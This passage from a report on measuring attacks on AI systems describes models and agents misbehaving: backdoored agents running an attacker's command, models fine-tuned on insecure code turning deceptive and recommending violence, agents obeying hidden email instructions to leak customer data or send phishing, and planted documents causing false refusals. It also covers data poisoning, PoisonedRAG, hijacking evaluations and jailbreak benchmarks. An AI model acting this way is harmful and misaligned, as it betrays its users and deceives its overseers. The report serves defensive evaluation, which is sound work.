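In these figures, a prompt counts as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success.

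In control tests, models trained without poison never produced the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned models never produced it on a standard set of command-line tasks, and did so in at most 0.06% of tries when the researchers removed the trigger from the attack prompts. The backdoor also had no visible effect on capability tests. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, against 58.3% for the clean model.

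### False medical information

Some data poisoning works without a trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted AI-written medical misinformation into the Pile, a widely used training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the health system where members of the team work, replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of harmful medical content.

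Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes researchers who replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with 2,000 false articles about vaccines, which cost $5 to generate, and found "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This could mean an increase of 4.8 percentage points or a much smaller increase of 4.8% of the original rate. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information when 0.001% of the tokens were replaced, but measuring the effect of the attack requires comparing this rate with that of an unaltered model.

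The poisoned models performed about as well as the controls on all five standard medical benchmarks that the team used, probably because a general medical exam has few questions on any one subject, so new errors about vaccines hardly affect the total. Multiple-choice questions may also miss falsehoods that appear when a model writes freely. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* sensibly concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety, and recommends testing for misinformation and checking outputs against biomedical knowledge bases.

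The *Nature Medicine* team built a checker of this kind. It compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a structured record of medical facts and how they relate. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This measure, called sensitivity, does not account for false alarms, so a hospital would also need to know how often the checker flags sound advice.

### Count or share of the data

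On current evidence, the number of poisoned examples predicts the effect of a backdoor attack better than their share of the training data. Of the researchers covered here, only Souly and colleagues held the number fixed while changing the amount of clean data. Hu and colleagues kept the dataset at 100 billion tokens, so reducing the number of poisoned documents also reduced their share, and the results don't separate the effects of the two.

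Their results show that 250 documents is not a general threshold. With the weaker trigger and the 4-billion-parameter model, 2,500 documents gave a success rate of only 1.4% over 32 tries. The full dose of 0.1%, about 500,000 documents, gave 20.0% in the same series. Each figure comes from a single training run. Three runs at the full dose averaged 10.5%, so chance in training also matters a good deal.

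Far fewer poisoned examples can be enough in fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that removed a model's refusals with a success rate of over 90%, after poisoning of about 90 (2%) of the 4,500 refusal examples in the fine-tuning data. A defender therefore has to specify the behaviour and the stage of training to estimate how many examples an attacker needs.

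The share of poisoned data may matter more when clean data contradicts the poison. The medical team estimated that an attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 poisoned articles. The vaccine experiment used 2,000 articles and one-twentieth as much data, so the estimate assumes that the share must stay constant. If only the number of articles mattered, 2,000 would be enough for Llama 2 as well. The backdoor experiments can't settle whether the share matters for vaccine misinformation, because a large dataset contains a lot of accurate text about vaccines but almost none about an attacker's trigger.

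### Emergent misalignment

In the studies described so far, models learned roughly what the poisoned data taught. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make quick money. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means behaving against the developer's intentions or human values.

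The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original study found 20% misaligned answers on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second result suggested that the effect depended on the context, in which an assistant gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, as well as on the code itself.

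That second control now looks weaker. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of open models by Dickson in which the educational version also raised misalignment significantly above the original model's level. The effect was small, though, since overall misalignment in that study was well under 1%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found that training on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. Fine-tuning on correct answers to the same kinds of question did not cause broad misalignment. Using reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model for bad advice also produced the effect.

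A small change to the weights can produce the effect. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers have reproduced it with methods ranging from full fine-tuning to rank-1 adapters. Wang and colleagues describe work by Turner and colleagues in which an adapter on a single weight matrix was enough. An adapter's size is therefore a poor guide to how much of a model's behaviour it can change.

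### Replications on other models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o. The model trained on insecure code was 13.4 percentage points more misaligned on their own set of 240 prompts and 23.1 points more on a test of deception. They then tried 12 open models, with two training runs each. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs, and three more in one.

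For each model, a version trained on insecure code was compared with one trained on secure code. This is a stricter baseline than the original model, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe.

Both of the consistently affected models have more than 200 billion parameters, and Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) later found no clear relationship with size in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained adapters for eight open models on 13 harmful datasets and measured eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. The most affected model had only 14 billion parameters. The training data probably explains part of the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein relied mainly on insecure code, which seems to affect small models less than bad advice does.

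Domingues and colleagues divide the change in each behaviour by the room it had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, and a rise from 10% to 30% gives 0.22, although both are 20 percentage points. This allows comparison between behaviours with very different baselines, but it makes increases in already common behaviours look large. These are the results for four of the eight models, averaged over the datasets:

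| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The last two are the newest models in the study. Their low averages are encouraging, but Gemma still became considerably more deceptive. Qwen3.8's result may be due to the method, because the adapters did not change an important part of the model's unusual design. Ministral's scores on capability tests also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence.

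A single misalignment rate can leave out most of this detail. Across the eight models, insecure code produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues also compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, and in 68% of the pairs at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. They trained each combination only once, so some of these differences could change in a second run.

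### Possible explanations

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning then rewards bad advice, imitating a malicious character more strongly reduces the loss, and the model also takes on that character's other habits.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can sometimes interpret. They found a feature associated with toxic characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They also searched a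 million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

These interventions are good evidence that the features can cause misalignment, but they do not explain why the same data affects some models and not others. Schreiber and Goldstein emphasise overtraining instead. In their experiments, models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of task performance. The two accounts are compatible, since a model could learn the task first and strengthen a harmful character later.

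### What this means for a mapping

Emergent misalignment shows that altered training data can affect a model's behaviour outside the subject of that data. A mapping that linked poisoned coding examples only to insecure code would be correct but incomplete, and a tester who relied on it would ask the model only for code. A useful entry would also list behaviours outside that subject and mark each as "not tested", "tested and not found" or "tested and found".

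Suppose the shop discovers that an intruder added false refund answers to its fine-tuning data. It should ask the model the usual 100 refund questions, then questions about deliveries, personal advice and other unrelated subjects. The best comparison is a copy of the supplier's original model fine-tuned on the corrected examples. Comparing the tampered model only with the original would mix the intruder's effect with that of the shop's own fine-tuning.

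Bad training examples do not always have a broad effect. Most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not show one consistently, and the experiments typically used thousands of bad examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, standard tests detected misalignment only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A few false answers about a refund period are a much weaker intervention, so the additional questions are a precaution.

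### Whether the effects last

Further training on clean data can remove a planted behaviour, weaken it or leave it almost unchanged. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded slowly under clean pre-training, and how quickly it faded depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training deactivated the backdoor that removed refusals. Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor survived preference training on data from the same collection. With the stronger trigger, the backdoor's success rate in the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

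The difference may come from what the clean data trained the model to do. Preference data about harmless answers is directly relevant to whether a model refuses a harmful request, but much less relevant to which command an agent runs. If this explanation is right, a developer can't rely on general safety training to remove a backdoor in an unrelated task.

Further training reversed most, but not all, of the emergent misalignment in one GPT-4o model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned. On a broader set of tests, however, some behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

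*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's apparent protection against bad training data came largely from a difference in answer length unrelated to safety, which is a reason to be careful with such results. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 sound examples seemed to correct the model, and it stayed well behaved through the second round of risky advice. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round made the model misaligned again.

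A test can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers added instructions that resembled the format of the coding data, the figure rose to 25.0%. With only 20% insecure code, it was still 22.3%.

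Models trained first on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful answers could also pass the standard tests, but still gave misaligned answers to prompts with cues from the coding data. In the educational version of the original experiment, which had seemed harmless, GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to prompts with such cues.

These models had acquired something like a backdoor, although nobody had planted one. Defenders can test for it more easily than for an ordinary backdoor because the cue resembles the bad training data. A developer who has found that data can write test questions with a similar subject and format, and repeat them after every later round of training.

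## Measuring the effects of hostile inputs

Altering a model's inputs while it is in use doesn't change its weights, so the effect is easier to measure than that of poisoned training data. The tester can run the same model on a clean input and a hostile one, with the clean run as the baseline, and doesn't need a second trained model. Which effects the tester should count depends on the component the attacker reaches.

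| Case | Component reached | Effect | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input to a classifier | The input itself | Wrong label | Robust accuracy |
| Planted document | Retrieved documents | False answer | Share of chosen questions that get the attacker's answer |
| Indirect prompt injection against an agent | Emails, web pages, tool results or anything else the agent reads | Unauthorised action or disclosure | Attack success rate |

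### Altered inputs to classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every permitted alteration. For a test set of *n* images:

robust accuracy = (images that the model labels correctly for every permitted alteration) ÷ *n*

The tester decides which changes to allow. The most common rule lets every colour value in an image change by up to a fixed amount. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the limit is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3%, a change people can barely see.

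One successful alteration is enough to disqualify an image, so an exact score would require trying every permitted alteration. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and each number can take up to 17 values within the limit. The number of possible versions of one image has about 3,780 digits. Testers therefore run a few strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. Many use AutoAttack, a standard group of four attacks, so that their results are comparable. The result is an upper bound on the exact score, because a better attack might cause errors on more images.

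The hypothetical classifier from earlier labelled 90 of 100 images correctly but got 63 of those wrong after the attack, so its robust accuracy is at most 27%.

Real classifiers can do much better if their developers train them on altered images. The model in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) correctly labelled 74% of altered CIFAR-10 images and about 94% of unaltered ones, so the attack lowered its accuracy by about 20 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary classifier for comparison, which gets about 95% without alterations and 0% with them. On ImageNet, a harder test with 1,000 labels, the leading models on RobustBench at that time reached about 60% on altered images, with the limit on alterations half as large.

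Even a perfect classifier might not score 100% on altered images, because some of the permitted alterations change a small, blurry picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90% as models and datasets grow. They also estimated, from a small test with people, that human performance levels off at about the same point.

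A bigger problem for defenders is that real attackers don't follow the 3% rule. The stickers that fooled a road sign classifier changed a few areas of the image completely and left the rest as it was. Cropping and blurring, which Apruzzese and colleagues found in real phishing pages, can change many pixels by far more than 3%. A robust accuracy of 74% gives little indication of how well a model resists such changes.

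The standard test can also overstate the danger. It usually gives the attacker full knowledge of the weights and exact control over every pixel. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign has neither, and the camera, weather and viewing angle change the image in ways they can't predict.

A defender should therefore choose the permitted alterations to match what an attacker can do to the input. If the shop uses a classifier to check customers' photographs of damaged goods, customers can crop a picture, change the lighting or edit it on a phone. A test with those alterations would be more useful to the shop than a CIFAR-10 score. Any record of a robust accuracy figure should list the permitted alterations, because the figure means very little without them.

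### Planted documents in a retrieval store

An attacker who plants a document in a retrieval store also needs the rest of the system to cooperate. The search component has to retrieve the document, and the model then has to rely on it. If the attacker's answer never appears otherwise:

attack success rate = share of questions that retrieve a planted document × share of those that get the attacker's answer

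If the search component retrieves a planted document for 90% of questions and the model adopts its answer in 80% of those cases, the attack success rate is 72%. Measuring the two rates separately helps a defender decide whether to work on the search component or the model.

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*, presented at the USENIX Security conference. They chose questions with short factual answers, picked a wrong answer for each, and planted five texts per question in a large document store. The table gives the results with PaLM 2, a Google language model, when the attacker had no access to the search component's internals.

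| Document store | Texts in the store | Planted texts per question | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 5 | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 5 | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | 5 | 91% |

Five planted texts in a store of 2.7 million amount to about one in 536,000. The size of the store offers little protection because the search component gives the model only the few passages that best match the question, so a planted text has to outrank only the other passages on its subject.

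The study's success rates have no baseline, but a model would rarely give one particular wrong answer by chance. The rates apply only to questions that the attacker chose in advance, so the average effect across all of a service's users could be tiny.

PaLM 2 is an old model, and a newer one might be better at detecting conflicts between its sources. The experiment also relied on the attacker being able to add texts to the store, which is realistic for a store built from public web pages but much less so for one that only a few employees can edit.

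The shop's intruder edited the only page about refunds, so the model received nothing that contradicted the change. In the study, the attacker could only add pages. This leaves the correct page in place, so the model may receive both refund periods, 30 days and 60 days. The shop should test these two cases separately, because the model might handle the second much better.

### Three outcomes of an injected instruction

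A planted document can also contain an instruction instead of a false fact. An agent may act on that instruction, so the tester has to distinguish between the model repeating the instruction, attempting the action and completing it.

Suppose the shop replaces its chatbot with an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up orders and sends replies. A tester sends it 100 emails, each with a hidden instruction to forward other customers' orders to an outside address. The shop's email software blocks most outside addresses. These invented results count each email once, under the most serious outcome:

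| Outcome | Emails |
|---|---|
| The instruction has no visible effect | 58 |
| The model repeats the instruction in its summary and does nothing else | 30 |
| The model tries to send the orders, but the email software blocks the message | 9 |
| The orders reach the outside address | 3 |

A researcher could report an attack success rate of 42%, 12% or 3% from this one test. The 42% figure is the least useful because repeating an instruction isn't always a mistake. A good summary might warn staff that the email contained a suspicious request. An automated judge that searched the output for words from the injected text would count that warning as a successful attack.

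The 12% measures how often the model obeys the attacker, while the 3% measures how often the whole system does what the attacker wanted. A defender needs both figures, because the nine blocked messages would become leaks if somebody relaxed the email settings.

Some studies count an attack as successful only if the agent completes both the user's task and the attacker's. The competition in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) used this rule, but the paper's automated attacks only had to make the agent complete the attacker's task. The stricter rule makes sense for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, since a user whose request failed is more likely to investigate. It also produces lower success rates for the same agent, so results under the two rules are not comparable.

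### How permissions turn an error into a leak

The agent's permissions largely determine whether an attempted action succeeds. In each row below, the model mistakenly accepts the instruction in the email as if the shop had written it.

| What the agent can do | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Read the email and write a summary for staff | A strange sentence in the summary |
| Read orders and write drafts that staff must approve | A draft containing private data, which staff can delete if they notice it |
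| Read orders and send email only to the customer who owns each order | A blocked message |
| Read any order and send email to anyone | A data leak |

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), Anthropic says that an agent is exposed to attack if it can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. An attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

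Removing either permission limits the damage even if the model remains just as easy to fool. This is often the simpler fix. The shop needs only an afternoon to stop its agent from emailing strangers, but it can't retrain a model it rents.

The list of ways data can leave the system has to be complete. An agent with no email tool can still leak data if the application displaying its answers automatically loads images from outside addresses. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an assistant can expose private data without permission to send messages to strangers. Staff approval is also a weaker barrier than it looks if staff have to approve hundreds of drafts a day.

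### The US government's agent hijacking evaluation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take unintended, harmful actions. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests of agents running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

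CAISI's tests used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four environments: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across material containing a hostile instruction while doing it. CAISI counted an attack as successful if the agent completed the attacker's task.

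The model resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks fairly well, with the strongest succeeding 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on workspace tasks they had set aside for testing. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so the attackers had not needed to know exactly what the agent would be doing.

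Both tests used the same model, so the weakness that let the newer attacks succeed 81% of the time already existed when the older attacks were succeeding 11% of the time. A low success rate is therefore evidence only of how well a model resists the particular attacks tested.

CAISI also added attacker tasks that AgentDojo lacked: running an untrusted program, sending out large amounts of user data, and sending personalised phishing emails to the user's contacts. The agent frequently carried out all three.

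An average success rate can obscure large differences between attacks. One comparison covered five attacker tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to an unknown recipient to emailing away the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when the testers tried each attack 25 times. The rate was low for the ransom task but high for running a malicious script. The script is the more urgent problem because it succeeds often and gives the attacker a way into the user's computer. But the low rate for the ransom task is not very reassuring, since a company could lose its files in a single successful attack.

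Results also differ between developers. In a later post, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading US models.

### Public red-teaming competitions

Outside testers can find attacks that a small government team would miss. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform run by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it. Participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers, without knowing which model they were attacking. They could type instructions directly or hide them in material the agent would read. The agents' tools were simulated, so successful attacks harmed nobody.

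Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or just over 3%, succeeded. That rate does not measure the risk from a typical attacker, because participants could experiment freely and many failed attempts were probably steps towards one that worked. A real attacker might have less practice, or might buy a method that someone else had perfected. The number of successes is more informative, because a developer's own staff could not easily have produced so many working examples.

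A competition's rules also affect which attacks it collects. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the prize for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge was $200, and participants could take it from the current holder by finding a shorter one. This rewards clever, compact attacks, but a real attacker has no reason to keep a hostile web page short.

Gray Swan now regularly holds competitions on indirect prompt injection. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists one in the last quarter of 2025 and five between January and August 2026. Participants try to get a model to do something hard to reverse, such as leak private data, destroy data, compromise a system or make an unintended payment.

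Researchers then use the successful attacks to test other models. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 2,679 attacks covering 41 harmful behaviours, taking up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and behaviour. They withheld most of the attack texts but published the rest of their test kit, so that other researchers could use the method without a collection of working attacks becoming public.

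Every attack in such a benchmark has worked at least once, so a model's score on it can't be compared with the 3% from the open competition. Models targeted in the competitions are also at a disadvantage, because participants tailored some of the attacks to them. Anthropic therefore now reports benchmark results only for models that weren't targeted.

### Injection rates in late-2026 system cards

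The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 contains several injection tests with very different results. The percentages below are shares of attempts, except in the first row, which gives the chance of at least one success within the stated number of attempts.

| Test | Attempts | Without injection-specific safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 37 scenarios | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
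| | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding, older automated attacker, 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker, same 40 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Computer use, automated attacker, 14 scenarios | 200 per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |

In the computer-use tests, the model operates an ordinary screen interface. The main safeguard is a probe that checks incoming material for signs of an injected instruction. For web browsing, Anthropic added a classifier that can block dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the probe and the classifier.

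The two coding tests differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger one for longer and on more varied attacks, and both attackers had trained on the scenarios used in the test. Anthropic rightly calls this a highly permissive threat model, since few outsiders could practise on a company's exact setup. The comparison is still valuable because Claude Opus 5 looked fairly safe against the older attacker, failing 2.68% of the time with extended reasoning switched on, but failed 90.93% of the time against the stronger one.

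The results are also harder to interpret because Fable 5.1 did not answer every request sent to it. When a classifier detects possible cybersecurity content, the system passes the request to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests. Opus 4.8 obeyed the attacker in nearly nine out of ten of the requests it received, while none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

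The 56.87% figure is therefore a poor measure of Fable 5.1, though it fairly describes what a customer would have experienced without the probes. An analyst who recorded only the product's name would attribute the result to the wrong model. As with Anthropic's misdirected requests in 2025, the list of components should include the software that decides which model handles a request.

Passing requests to an older model does not always make much difference to the attack success rate. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that the older model handled (0.06%) and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled directly (0.07%).

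Models from different developers are also hard to compare on that benchmark. After 15 attempts, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. These figures suggest a real advantage for Anthropic's models, but the test conditions may have differed. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards, while Anthropic understands that other companies' models ran as publicly available services, which may have included such safeguards.

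A score can also change while the model stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the Gray Swan benchmark. The September system card gives 4.8%. Between the two reports, the test gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the testing setup changed, so the two figures don't show that Opus 5 became easier to attack.

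The success of an attack also depends on the kind of task, but a company can't assume that one kind is always safer. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. In a test with a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, which safeguards reduced to 57.1%. Fable 5.1, however, did much worse in coding than in computer use against the automated attackers. On the Gray Swan benchmark the order was reversed, and the success rate after 15 attempts was 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use.

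OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resists rather than the share that succeed. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, gives 99.79% for indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or from about one attempt in 27 to one in 476.

The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduced in July. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks. The improvement is real, but part of it may be specific to the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces, and an attacker who works differently might succeed more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* warns that such percentages give the share of successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability that a customer will suffer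 a breach.

It would be tempting to put the 0.21% for Astra beside the 56.87% or the 0.1% for Fable 5.1 and declare a winner. The attackers, tasks and safeguards were all different, so none of these comparisons is fair. A record of an injection rate needs at least the following:

- the model that answered, including any fallback
- the task and the agent's tools
- the source of the attacks, and whether their makers had practised on the target
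- the number of attempts
- the safeguards that were on
- the outcome that counted as a success

Testers can misreport the settings they used. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from Claude models that had reasoned before answering, because the default setting had changed. Anthropic corrected the results in the September card.

### Wasted computation and needless refusals

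Some hostile inputs slow a model down without making its answers wrong. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted distracting material in documents read by reasoning models, which produce intermediate text before they answer. The models still answered correctly, but took up to 18 times as long on one set of questions and up to 46 times as long on another.

This effect would raise the shop's bill without showing up in an accuracy test. Suppose the shop's chatbot answers 10,000 questions a day at one cent each, and for 2% of them it retrieves a page that makes the answer cost 18 times as much. Those 200 answers add 200 × 17 cents, or $34, to a daily bill of $100. The factor of 18 was the worst case in one set of questions, so a real estimate should use the shop's own average.

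Planted documents can also stop a model from answering, which Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025) call "jamming" in *Machine Against the RAG*. They showed that a single added document can make a retrieval system decline a particular question on the supposed grounds that it lacks the information or that an answer would be unsafe. To users, such a refusal looks like an ordinary limitation of the product, so few would report it as an attack.

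Some systems now have a very low baseline rate of refusing harmless requests. In Anthropic's tests of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the developer interface without a system prompt and 0.34% on the consumer service Claude.ai. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 0.59% and 1.54% respectively. A reasonably large test would therefore reveal an attack that made either model refuse 5% of such requests.

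A shop can't use these baselines directly, because they come from single questions asked without retrieved documents and they count refusals on sensitive subjects. A jammed chatbot might instead reply that it can't find the returns policy, and a judge looking for safety refusals could miss that reply. The shop should ask its usual 100 refund questions and count every reply that fails to give the refund period, whatever reason the chatbot gives.

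Agents need a similar check, because an injected instruction might fail to make an agent leak anything and still cause it to abandon the user's task. A tester who counts only completed attacks would record this as a success for the defence. AgentDojo avoids this by also measuring how many of the users' tasks an agent completes while under attack.

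## Testing whether an attack causes the effect

A chatbot may appear to give more wrong answers during an attack for reasons other than the attack. The supplier may have updated the model, or the grader may have misread the replies. A tester has to rule out such explanations before linking a technique to an effect, and a high attack success rate alone doesn't rule them out.

### What a study needs

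| Feature of the study | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| An untouched control: the same system and questions without the attack | The system would have behaved this way anyway |
| A harmless change of the same size | Any change to the component would have had this effect |
| Repeated runs | The result came from chance |
| A result defined in advance | The researchers picked whichever measure happened to move |
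| Tests on other models | The effect comes from a peculiarity of one model |

In the shop's case, the untouched control is the original page, with which the chatbot gets 2 of the 100 refund questions wrong. For the harmless change, staff could reword the page but keep the refund period at 30 days. Suppose the chatbot then gets 6 wrong, because the search component finds the reworded page less often, and gets 95 wrong with the false page. Rewording alone would account for 4 of the 93 additional errors, and the false refund period for the other 89.

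The harmless change is easy to leave out, but without it a tester can mistake a side effect of editing for an effect of the attack. Testers should also alternate attacked and unattacked runs. If they run all the controls on Monday and all the attacks on Tuesday, a fault like Anthropic's misdirected requests could cause the entire difference between the two sets of results.

Researchers need to run each test repeatedly because language models' output is partly random. For poisoning, they should repeat the training as well as the questions, since two models trained on the same poisoned data can behave quite differently. They should also define in advance which result would count as an effect, because someone who checks ten unrelated measures at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when the attack does nothing.

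Testing an attack on other models shows how widely the causal claim holds, though it adds little to the claim about the first model. How widely it holds matters for a catalogue because each entry covers a technique in general. For example, training on insecure code misaligned some open models but not others.

### Why success rates are hard to compare

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that studies of attacks on language models often compare results that were measured differently. They draw an analogy with clinical trials, where no doctor would prefer a new treatment because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

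A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model found that one succeeded on 89% of requests and the other on 31%. The first method had 392 responses to choose from for each request, while the second had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses, so the two figures don't show which method is better.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreak methods on three open models with the same 50 harmful requests. On one model, a method that rewrites the request beat a method that wraps it in fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting method could produce up to 25 responses per request and the fiction method only one. When the researchers allowed each method five responses, the fiction method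 won by 50 points. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

The control, which is the same request without the attack, needs as many attempts as the attack. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat in about 50 attempts, compared with 31% for plain requests asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues later asked each plain request 50 times and succeeded on 83%. The jailbreak's advantage may therefore be closer to 5 percentage points than 57. The comparison is rough because the later study used a different grader and set the model to choose its words much more randomly than usual.

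Studies also differ in the attacker's goal. The "harmful" requests in Chu and colleagues' study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, which a model can answer without breaking any sensible rule. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. A high success rate on requests like these shows mainly that the model answers ordinary questions.

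Attacker effort is harder to measure. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two attacks that use the same number of responses can need very different amounts of computation, because some use extra models or long searches to prepare each attempt. Effort also includes adapting the attack to the target. CAISI's hijacking tests showed that a fixed set of attacks can understate what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

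### Graders that disagree

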